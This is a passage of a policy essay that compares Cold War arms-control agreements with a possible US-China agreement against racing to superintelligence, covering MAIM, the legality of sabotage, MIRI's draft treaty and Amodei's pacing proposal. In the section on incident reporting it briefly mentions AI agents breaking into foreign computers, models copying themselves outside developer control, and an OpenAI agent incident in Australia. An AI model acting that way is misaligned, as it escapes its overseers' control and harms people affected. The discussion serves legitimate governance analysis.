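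The ABM Treaty also avoided naming spy satellites, because both governments kept theirs officially secret. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, based on declassified files, describes how NASA suggested in 1969 that the two countries build openly acknowledged satellites just for verification. Officials turned this down, and the negotiators settled on the euphemism "national technical means". Under Article XII, each side uses its national technical means to check compliance, promises not to interfere with the other's, and may not deliberately hide things from them.

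The euphemism still caused disagreement. The Americans planned to state for the record that nobody would have to change current practices, and the Soviet delegation agreed to stay silent in response. In February 1972 the delegation changed its mind and said that Article XII was enough. American agencies then disagreed about whether they needed a formal statement, and one officer worried that without one Moscow might later challenge the satellites. The article as signed does not mention satellites, but both sides knew what it meant. Richard Garwin and Roald Sagdeev, an American and a Soviet physicist, credit the treaty with setting the precedent of accepting satellite surveillance and banning interference with it. They also stress that the treaty permits only the defences it lists.

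The clause is hard to transfer to AI, particularly because a spy program inside a datacentre's computers may be able to wreck a training run as well as watch it. A satellite that photographs a missile silo can't damage it, so a state can safely tolerate the satellite. But a government that promised to leave such spy programs alone would be giving its rival the means of sabotage. MAIM's proponents might accept that, but the datacentre's owner probably wouldn't.

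The people who ran the satellites were less confident in them than the negotiators were. An officer at the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the agency responsible for American spy satellites, wrote of having to moderate the "patent optimism" about verification in other agencies' drafts. Counting large sites was fairly easy. But according to a declassified NRO paper, limits on the quality of weapons, such as limits on improving air defences, are usually harder to check than limits on their number. Some Americans feared that the Soviet Union would upgrade its many anti-aircraft missiles to stop warheads. Washington responded by announcing which tests it would treat as evidence of a violation, such as firing one of these missiles at an incoming warhead, which the Soviets would have to do in the open.

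The negotiators had no such solution for missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target. The NRO looked for a way to ban tests of these missiles without banning its own satellites, which dropped several capsules of film back to Earth. Colonel Lew Allen reported that none of the falling objects' timing, weight or propulsion would reliably distinguish a film capsule from a warhead. The Americans also had their own multiple-warhead programme to protect. The 1972 agreements left the issue for later, and during the 1970s both countries fitted such warheads to hundreds of missiles.

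Cheating on missile defence was slow as well as visible. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The two governments argued about it until 1989, when the Soviet foreign minister admitted that it was a violation and Moscow agreed to dismantle it. According to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, the treaty had created a Standing Consultative Commission for questions of compliance. Diplomats had time to argue because a single radar could not defend the Soviet Union, and a full system would have taken many more years to build.

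The United States left the treaty on 13 June 2002, after the required six months' notice. In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2001), Bush said the treaty hindered defence against terrorists and rogue states. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia, which could overcome missile defences, according to PBS (2001). The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia renounced START II, a treaty on offensive weapons that had never entered into force.

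Thirty years is a good record for an agreement between rivals. Six months' notice was generous for missile defence, because a new system takes years to deploy. Under an AI agreement, a state that gave the same notice might complete much of an intelligence recursion soon after the notice period ended. Its rivals could hardly be sure that it had not started early.

### Destroying satellites in tests

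A missile that hits a satellite scatters debris that can damage other countries' satellites for years. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have shown that they can destroy a satellite this way, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Antisatellite Missile Tests*. Each had destroyed at least one of its own satellites before any country pledged not to conduct such tests, and Russia's test in November 2021 produced thousands of fragments. The tests were rare, but there was otherwise little restraint to write down.

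In April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would stop conducting destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from Earth, and asked other countries to do the same. Canada followed in May. On 7 December the UN General Assembly's *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022) called on all states to make the commitment. It passed with 155 in favour, 9 against and 9 abstaining. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained. The resolution is not legally binding.

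By October 2023, 37 states had made the pledge, far fewer than had voted for the resolution, even though most governments could pledge without giving anything up. The norm had wide support, but the states that mattered most were the four that had destroyed a satellite in this way, and only the United States among them had made the pledge.

The American pledge also required little sacrifice. The United States had shot down a satellite in 2008 and knew that its missile worked, and the pledge allows it to keep the missile and test it without hitting anything. Russia and China have long promoted a different treaty, which would ban placing weapons in space. If a rule stops tests after the leading power has finished its own, other states will see it as a way to preserve that power's lead. Beijing raised a similar objection to American proposals for an AI slowdown.

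Violations of the pledge are easy to detect, because radar operators in several countries can see a cloud of debris, and nobody can pass it off as routine maintenance. If China and Russia ever decide that debris harms them more than tests benefit them, they can adopt the rule without negotiating over inspections. So far, the ease of detecting violations has not persuaded them to do so.

### Two promises that went wrong

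President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty required it. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, with the Soviet Union among its sponsors. It allows work with dangerous microbes for peaceful or protective purposes, so the difference between a vaccine plant and a weapons plant may lie in what the managers intend. The convention provided for no inspectors, but a state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

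The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise for more than a decade. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Some of the scientists involved appear to have believed that the Americans were cheating too. The United States had closed its weapons programme, but the treaty gave it no way to prove this to anyone who doubted it.

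The second promise concerned commercial hacking. On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or "knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by computer to help its own companies. Unlike the superpowers with satellites, the two sides had not practised restraint beforehand. American officials had accused China of stealing on a huge scale, charged five Chinese officers in 2014, and threatened sanctions shortly before the summit. The wording let Xi make the promise without admitting to any past theft.

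Analysts still dispute how far China kept the promise. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported a marked fall in successful break-ins by groups based in China. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and publicity about the hacking may have contributed as much as the agreement did. Detected break-ins are also an unreliable measure, since better hackers get caught less often. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement, but Beijing denied it.

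The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage, so a hacker who copied the plans of a jet engine broke it only if the copy was meant for a manufacturer rather than the air force. Investigators can sometimes identify the hacker, but they rarely see what happens to the file afterwards. American officials and independent analysts could therefore study the same break-ins and disagree about whether China was complying.

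### The six cases side by side

| Case | Clarity of the line | Gain from cheating | Observability | Prior practice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests above ground | High: any explosion counts | Small, because underground tests stayed legal | High | A pause of almost three years, which collapsed | Treaty in 1963, which its three original parties kept |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | High | Small | Launches visible, contents hidden | Neither side had done it | Resolution in 1963, treaty in 1967; no known breach |
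| Missile defence and spy satellites | High for sites and numbers, lower for upgrades | Large, but slow to arrive | High for large sites | Both tolerated satellites and had few defences | Treaty in 1972; the United States left in 2002 |
| Destructive anti-satellite tests | High: debris | Small for states that have already tested | High | All four capable states had tested | Pledges and a UN resolution from 2022; three of the four stayed out |
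| Biological weapons | Low: depends on purpose | Uncertain | Low | The United States had stopped, the Soviet Union had not | Treaty in 1972, secretly violated |
| Commercial cyber theft | Low: depends on purpose | Large, and repeated | Break-ins partly visible, purpose hidden | None | Joint pledge in 2015; compliance disputed |
| A bid for superintelligence | Low, unless states choose a crude limit | Possibly permanent dominance | Large sites visible, work inside hidden | No clear restraint | No agreement |

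The three lasting agreements, on tests, orbital weapons and missile defence, all forbade activities that a state could recognise without knowing its rival's intentions. Each side could monitor the other with its own equipment, without needing permission. A cheater would also have gained little, or would have taken so long that the other side could respond. By contrast, the Soviet biological programme and the dispute over hacking involved activities that were legal for one purpose and forbidden for another.

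Whether rivals could check each other's compliance depended partly on what they agreed to cover. Diplomats made the test ban verifiable by leaving out underground tests, and they made the 1972 agreements easier to verify by leaving out multiple warheads. They could leave these out because a partial agreement was still useful. A ban on most bids for superintelligence would be much less useful if a kind it left out could still give a state a decisive advantage.

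Prior practice seems to help, but not in a simple way. The superpowers had tolerated satellites and kept bombs out of orbit for some years before they wrote either practice down. With nuclear tests, however, the practice had already broken down when they signed the treaty, and the memory of the Soviet Union resuming tests made Americans more suspicious of unwritten promises. A failed pause on AI might therefore still lead to a treaty, though the United States and the Soviet Union had two years to recover after their pause on testing failed.

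A bid for superintelligence most resembles a biological weapons programme, because ordinary AI work could hide it much as civilian research hid the Soviet one. A frontier datacentre is easier to find than a germ laboratory, but the gain from cheating could be far greater. Superintelligence might give a state permanent control over its rival, which Soviet generals could not expect from anthrax.

Missile defence is the most encouraging comparison, because the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years even though successful cheating could have upset the nuclear balance. It lasted partly because radars and interceptor sites took years to build, which gave the other side time to respond. If superintelligence also required years of visible construction, states could monitor it in the same way. But an intelligence recursion, with AI systems developing better AI systems inside existing datacentres,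 would take away that time to respond.

Selection bias is a serious problem for these comparisons, because agreements leave texts and archives that historians can easily find, while a tacit restraint may leave no record. Some unwritten restraints have held, like the one against using nuclear weapons, which the nuclear powers have never put into a treaty among themselves. Others led only to talks. The contents of FAS's *The History of US Antisatellite Weapon Systems* record American and Soviet negotiations over anti-satellite weapons between 1977 and 1979, but the two sides reached no agreement. In April 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union announced parallel cuts in their production of nuclear material for weapons, but more than sixty years later there is still no treaty to end that production.

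Three of these six agreements lasted for decades, but that doesn't mean a norm against bids for superintelligence has a 50% chance of lasting as long. Nobody knows how many other restraints should be counted, and these six are famous partly because of how they turned out. They also aren't independent. The same governments agreed to the test ban and the resolution on orbital weapons within three months of each other, a year after a crisis had nearly led them into nuclear war.

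## What could rivals put in writing?

The test ban, the Outer Space Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty each gave their parties a right to withdraw but did not spell out how one party would punish another for cheating. Anyone drafting a text on superintelligence has to decide whether to leave out the punishment too, because MAIM depends on a penalty that is hard to put in writing.

### Could a text permit sabotage?

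Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the "threat or use of force" between states. A missile strike on a datacentre is force, and most governments that have stated a view think a cyberattack with similar effects is too. Because the article covers threats, a government might breach it by announcing that it would bomb a rival's training run. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that declaring a readiness to use force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful.

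The main exception is Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state can also act when an attack is imminent, but a training run that might produce a dangerous AI next year is far from an imminent attack. In June 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor, saying Iraq meant to use it to build bombs. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter.

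The UN Charter's limits on the use of force did not prevent the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, and the United States and China can each veto any Security Council resolution against themselves. The Charter therefore probably has more influence on which agreements they would sign than on whether they would attack.

Two states could try to get around the Charter by each consenting in advance to attacks on its own datacentres. But Article 103 makes a state's Charter duties override its other treaties, and a treaty that permits aggression is void. The nearest precedent is also discouraging. In a 1960 treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved the right to take "action" to restore the constitutional order in Cyprus. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974, and lawyers still dispute whether "action" included force.

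Covert hacking might fall short of force, but it would conflict with norms that both countries helped to write. In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace, and all UN members reaffirmed them in 2021. One norm is that states should not break international law by damaging infrastructure that the public depends on. Each state decides which infrastructure qualifies, and the United States already includes information technology.

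International law does allow a milder response. A state injured by another's breach of a legal duty may take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful. They must be proportionate and involve no force, and the injured state normally has to ask the offender to stop first. Quietly corrupting a training run might qualify. But a bid for superintelligence doesn't clearly breach any legal duty today, so a state that sabotaged one would struggle to justify the sabotage as a countermeasure. If a treaty banned bids, the state could make that argument even if the treaty didn't mention sabotage. A non-binding declaration wouldn't provide the same justification, because breaking one is not unlawful.

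### Should governments declare the threat anyway?

The main argument for declaring the threat is that rivals would be less likely to misread an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same argument for clear escalation ladders. A declared threat would also reach companies and their investors, who might avoid projects that a foreign government had threatened to wreck.

One argument against declaring a red line is that rivals can work just below it, and this also applies to a published compute cap. In a January 1950 speech, US secretary of state Dean Acheson described a line of Pacific territories that the United States would defend. South Korea was outside it, and North Korea invaded that June. Historians dispute how much the speech mattered, but officials have been wary of drawing such lines since.

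A declaration also commits leaders to act. In August 2012 President Obama said that using chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line. A year later a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds. Obama had little support in Congress for air strikes and settled for an agreement, arranged with Russia's help, under which Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons. That may have been a better result than bombing, but critics still cite it as proof that American threats are empty. A president who wanted to avoid the same criticism might attack a Chinese datacentre on weak evidence. With a warning system like the one in the earlier example, nearly three-quarters of alarms would be false.

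The case for silence looks stronger for a public text. Private warnings could give governments much of the benefit of clarity, and leaders can drop them without humiliation. But a private warning may never reach the companies that set the pace of research in the United States.

A text could instead set out the restraint, the assurance and the checking, with no mention of a threat. India and Pakistan gave each other such an assurance in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, including in years when they fought. The United States and China could similarly promise not to attack any datacentre that the other had declared and opened to inspection. The lists would help an attacker find targets, but India and Pakistan have accepted that risk. The promise wouldn't cover undeclared datacentres, and the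 two states wouldn't need to write down what might happen to them.

### Six texts, from the weakest to the strongest

| Text | What a state would promise | Threshold | Incentive | Observability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | To tell the other side about serious AI accidents | Must define an incident, but not a bid | Costs little except embarrassment | Poor: a concealed accident may never come out |
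| Parallel declarations | Not to make a bid if the other doesn't | Vague unless the wording matches | Costs most to whoever expects to win | Adds nothing |
| Notice of large training runs | To announce runs above a certain size | A number, which can be crude | Gives up some secrecy but no capability | Fair for the largest runs |
| Humans in charge of AI research | To keep people directing research | Blurred, unless the rule is a waiting period | Slows whoever automates most | Poor from outside, better with evaluators on site |
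| Non-interference with monitoring | Not to hide large projects or blind agreed monitors | A list of forbidden acts | Makes a compliant state easier to attack | Improves it |
| Verified cap or moratorium | To stay below limits and admit inspectors | Numbers that date quickly, plus limits on research | The leader gives up its lead | Fair for large sites, poor for small projects and new algorithms |

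Washington and Beijing have announced a channel for AI incidents, but they haven't defined what counts as an incident. A useful text would list examples, such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country or a model copying itself outside its developer's control. It would also set a reporting deadline, which would have to run from when the developer discovers the incident, since OpenAI took weeks to notice what its agent had done in Australia.

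A declaration against bids could be one sentence long. The United States might promise not to build AI that conducts AI research without human direction, or allow anyone in its jurisdiction to do so, as long as China made and kept the same promise. Neither government could check much of the other's compliance, but each would have said publicly that such research was wrong. If a company then announced a fully automated laboratory, its government would have to explain itself, which it doesn't have to do now.

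Rivals could promise to give notice of training runs, much as the two superpowers agreed in 1988 to give at least 24 hours' warning before launching long-range missiles. The main merit of such a rule is that hiding a large run would itself be a breach. If spies found an undeclared run, nobody would have to prove that the model was harmful or what the developer intended. But the notice would also tell a saboteur where and when to attack, so states might want to announce the size of a run and the week it starts without naming the building.

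A promise to keep humans in charge of AI research is easy to evade if one employee can approve everything. A waiting period is easier to apply because it depends on dates rather than on how much research AI does. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on later models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

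An invented example shows how much difference the length of the wait makes. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes six months to build, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Without a wait, ten generations take just under a year. If work on each generation has to wait until its predecessor is allowed to help, ten generations take:

- about 16 months with a 14-day wait;
- about 30 months with a 60-day wait;
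- about 39 months with a 90-day wait.

A wait would delay research by less than its full length, because people and older models would keep working in the meantime. It would also limit how often new models can join the research, but not how much better each one is. A foreign government couldn't tell from satellite images whether a company had complied.

States could promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring, which would extend the 1972 promise not to disrupt the other side's satellites. For AI, the promise would have to cover only methods that can't damage what they monitor, such as satellites or power sensors. It could forbid states to move large clusters underground, disguise their cooling equipment or punish staff who report violations. Neither country is likely to let its citizens report to a foreign government, so staff might report to a joint office instead. None of these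 rules requires a definition of a bid for superintelligence, so they would work well alongside the vaguer promises.

### MIRI's draft of a verified moratorium

Drafts of a treaty on the strongest terms already exist. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. In 2025, MIRI published a fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), which proposes halting progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people continue to use existing AI.

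The United States and China would lead a coalition that tried to include every country. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which could later admit states with significant power or special leverage over AI. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks, but the United States and China could each still verify compliance independently.

The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs are unrestricted. Some existing models, such as DeepSeek's R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, were trained with more compute than the upper limit allows. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because algorithms may improve before an agreement takes effect.

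Coalition members would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners used them, at first by giving inspectors continuous physical access. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip averaged 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 chips would reach the lower limit in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one. The chip rule would therefore protect the ban fairly well, but the approval system for medium-sized runs would depend partly on honesty.

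That protection weakens as algorithms improve. After two years of threefold annual gains, the same 16 chips could match the original two-year run in about 80 days, or about 20 days with sixfold gains. The draft therefore also restricts research, including research into other approaches to AI that might need far fewer chips. Inspectors would check that medium-sized runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. The draft allows narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

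The draft's penalties begin with diplomacy, economic sanctions and similar pressure. If these fail, states could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a project. So even a draft that calls for enforcement against anyone who builds superintelligence describes sabotage in general terms.

Scher and colleagues answer several objections:

- **Why not stop later?** Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once someone has trained one, governments would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, and that would be more intrusive.
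- **Could AI quickly solve the safety problem itself?** The first systems able to do the research might be untrustworthy, or not good enough at it, and more capable ones would bring more danger.
- **Would the agreement help authoritarian governments?** It would give states new powers to track chips and researchers. But without it, a superintelligence that stayed under control might answer to between one and ten people.
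- **Why let the chips survive?** Destroying them would give other states much more time to respond to a cheat, but it would also cost people the use of today's AI.

The reply about authoritarianism is persuasive only to readers who think superintelligence is close. Someone who expects it in 2060 would be accepting decades of surveillance to prevent a distant danger. The first reply is stronger because it holds even for people who think current models are harmless.

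Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the draft would require Washington to give up its lead and that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to change this. In the earlier model of a state acting alone, a 10% risk deters the state only if losing control is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. If the value of winning (V) is 10, a president would still make the bid when the harm from losing control (K) is 50, but not when it is 1,000.

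Even the second president would need to be confident that China was keeping the agreement. With a 10% risk and K = 1,000, he should abandon it if he thinks China has more than about a 9% chance of secretly building superintelligence first, assuming that defeat would be as bad as losing control. If defeat would be half as bad, the limit is about 18%. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders might one day weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

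### Two public appeals

MIRI's draft followed two much shorter appeals. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, had more than 200 prominent supporters, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates. Its website urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. By the end of November 2026, the talks between Washington and Beijing had produced no such agreement. The appeal describes dangers but leaves governments to choose the lines, which is most of the work. This allowed people with different worries to sign it.

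The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it. The organisers' polling found 64% agreement and 5% support for the status quo, according to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

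The statement is clearer than the red lines appeal about what to ban, but a government could not adopt it as it stands. It doesn't specify who would judge whether there is a scientific consensus, or whether buy-in from the American public would count in China. The organisers had the more modest aim of creating common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, that is part of a norm's emergence, before anyone has written its rules. MIRI says its draft describes what such a prohibition could look like in practice.

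### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing AI progress without stopping it. His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise forbid it.
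3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI followed. In 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers, Amodei thought slowing down made little sense. He now argues that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

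The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei compares one of them, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the superpowers. The newspaper objects that SALT limited missiles, which satellites could count, whereas nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside the companies. The obvious answer is to place evaluators inside them, but Beijing would have to trust those evaluators, and Chinese companies would have to admit them too.

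Like Beijing, the newspaper objects to a slowdown that would widen the American lead. It cites a game-theory model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which, under some conditions, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. In that model, a greater fear of catastrophe stops the follower from sprinting, but having fewer chips does not. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accepts that China will not agree to permanent second place, and recommends "the threat of throttling" to secure a deal that binds both sides. If that means restricting trade, governments could put the threat in writing, because the Charter's ban on force doesn't generally cover economic pressure.

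Amodei's language may also make a written agreement harder to reach. Falcucci points out in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* that Beijing is unlikely to negotiate over a text that calls it a "grave danger", and suggests starting from what both sides stand to lose.

Other critics doubt that "pacing" has a definite meaning. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks governments will soon try to slow AI and will use a flawed method unless someone works out a better one first. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

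In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out five principles for American law, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks people can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour a pause that included everyone. thezvi also reports that the companies have not given evaluators all the promised access, partly to protect trade secrets.

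Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, objects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei himself as saying that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which supports Lifland's point about the lead. Three waits of 90 days could use up most of that lead if China did not wait as well. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, then try hard to negotiate a deal such as MIRI's. It would resume research, as slowly as it safely could, only if Beijing seemed determined to race.

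Congress could combine the two approaches by requiring the waiting period for one year and renewing the requirement only if China adopted the same rule. The Soviet Union made a conditional offer of this kind when it suspended nuclear tests in 1958. The law would delay the United States by a few months at most, and it would test whether Beijing objects to any slowdown or only to one that starts while China is behind.

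### A ban on the chips instead of the training

In October 2026 a group of researchers proposed a "hardwired pause". They explain in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that states would stop making chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make chips that can only run approved models, in some cases because the model is built into the circuits. As these replaced older chips, people could keep using AI, but training a better one would become impractical. The researchers think the pause could last a decade or more.

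The hardwired pause has a better threshold than a compute cap, since a chip with one model built into it differs in kind from a chip that can train anything. It also relies on factories, which are few and easy to watch. But replacing the millions of frontier chips already in use would take years. Companies would also hesitate to buy hardware that becomes useless when a better approved model arrives, though a pause would make such arrivals less likely. The group expects serious cheating to require hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and better algorithms would steadily lower that number.

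### Are two signatures enough?

The United States and China could manage most of the weaker texts by themselves. A long moratorium would need more states. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the two countries made an agreement but didn't enforce it elsewhere, someone else would probably reach the present frontier in a couple of years. That would be enough time to negotiate a wider agreement, but not to solve the problems that MIRI wants solved first.

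Both governments would also have to bind their companies. Under international law, a state is usually responsible for what its officials do, but it is responsible for a private company's conduct only in special cases, such as when it directs the company. The Outer Space Treaty goes further by making states responsible for their companies' activities in space and requiring them to supervise those companies. A text on superintelligence would need a similar clause. Otherwise, a private laboratory in California could do what the text prohibits without putting the United States in breach.

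In practice, each government would need laws that required its companies to:

- report training runs and serious incidents by a deadline;
- keep records that inspectors could check;
- observe any cap or waiting period, including in foreign subsidiaries;
- admit evaluators and protect staff who report violations.

Voluntary promises would be a poor substitute. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, explains that a company that holds back can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals every week, so none wants to go first. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. In the article on Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, raises the opposite worry, that the largest laboratories would write the rules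 to suit themselves and that nobody would restrain the officials in charge. Rules that apply only above a high compute threshold would spare small companies but would not address his worry about officials.

Some other states could demand a lot in return for taking part. The hardwired-pause researchers note that only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that ASML depends on mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. The Netherlands and Germany could therefore help enforce an agreement or greatly weaken it, and they might want seats on the council. States without such leverage would probably ask for guaranteed access to permitted AI. Scher and colleagues propose offering them AI infrastructure and security, and sanctioning those that still refuse. Many governments complain that the nuclear powers never kept their side of a similar bargain in the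 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was to pursue disarmament.

Taiwan would be the most awkward participant. Inspectors tracking every advanced chip would have to start at TSMC's factories there, but Beijing would not sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. Diplomats have found ways around this before. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in Taiwan, which is not a member, under an arrangement that also involves the United States. Taiwan might resist a second arrangement of that kind, because its dominance in chips is one of other countries' main reasons for defending it.
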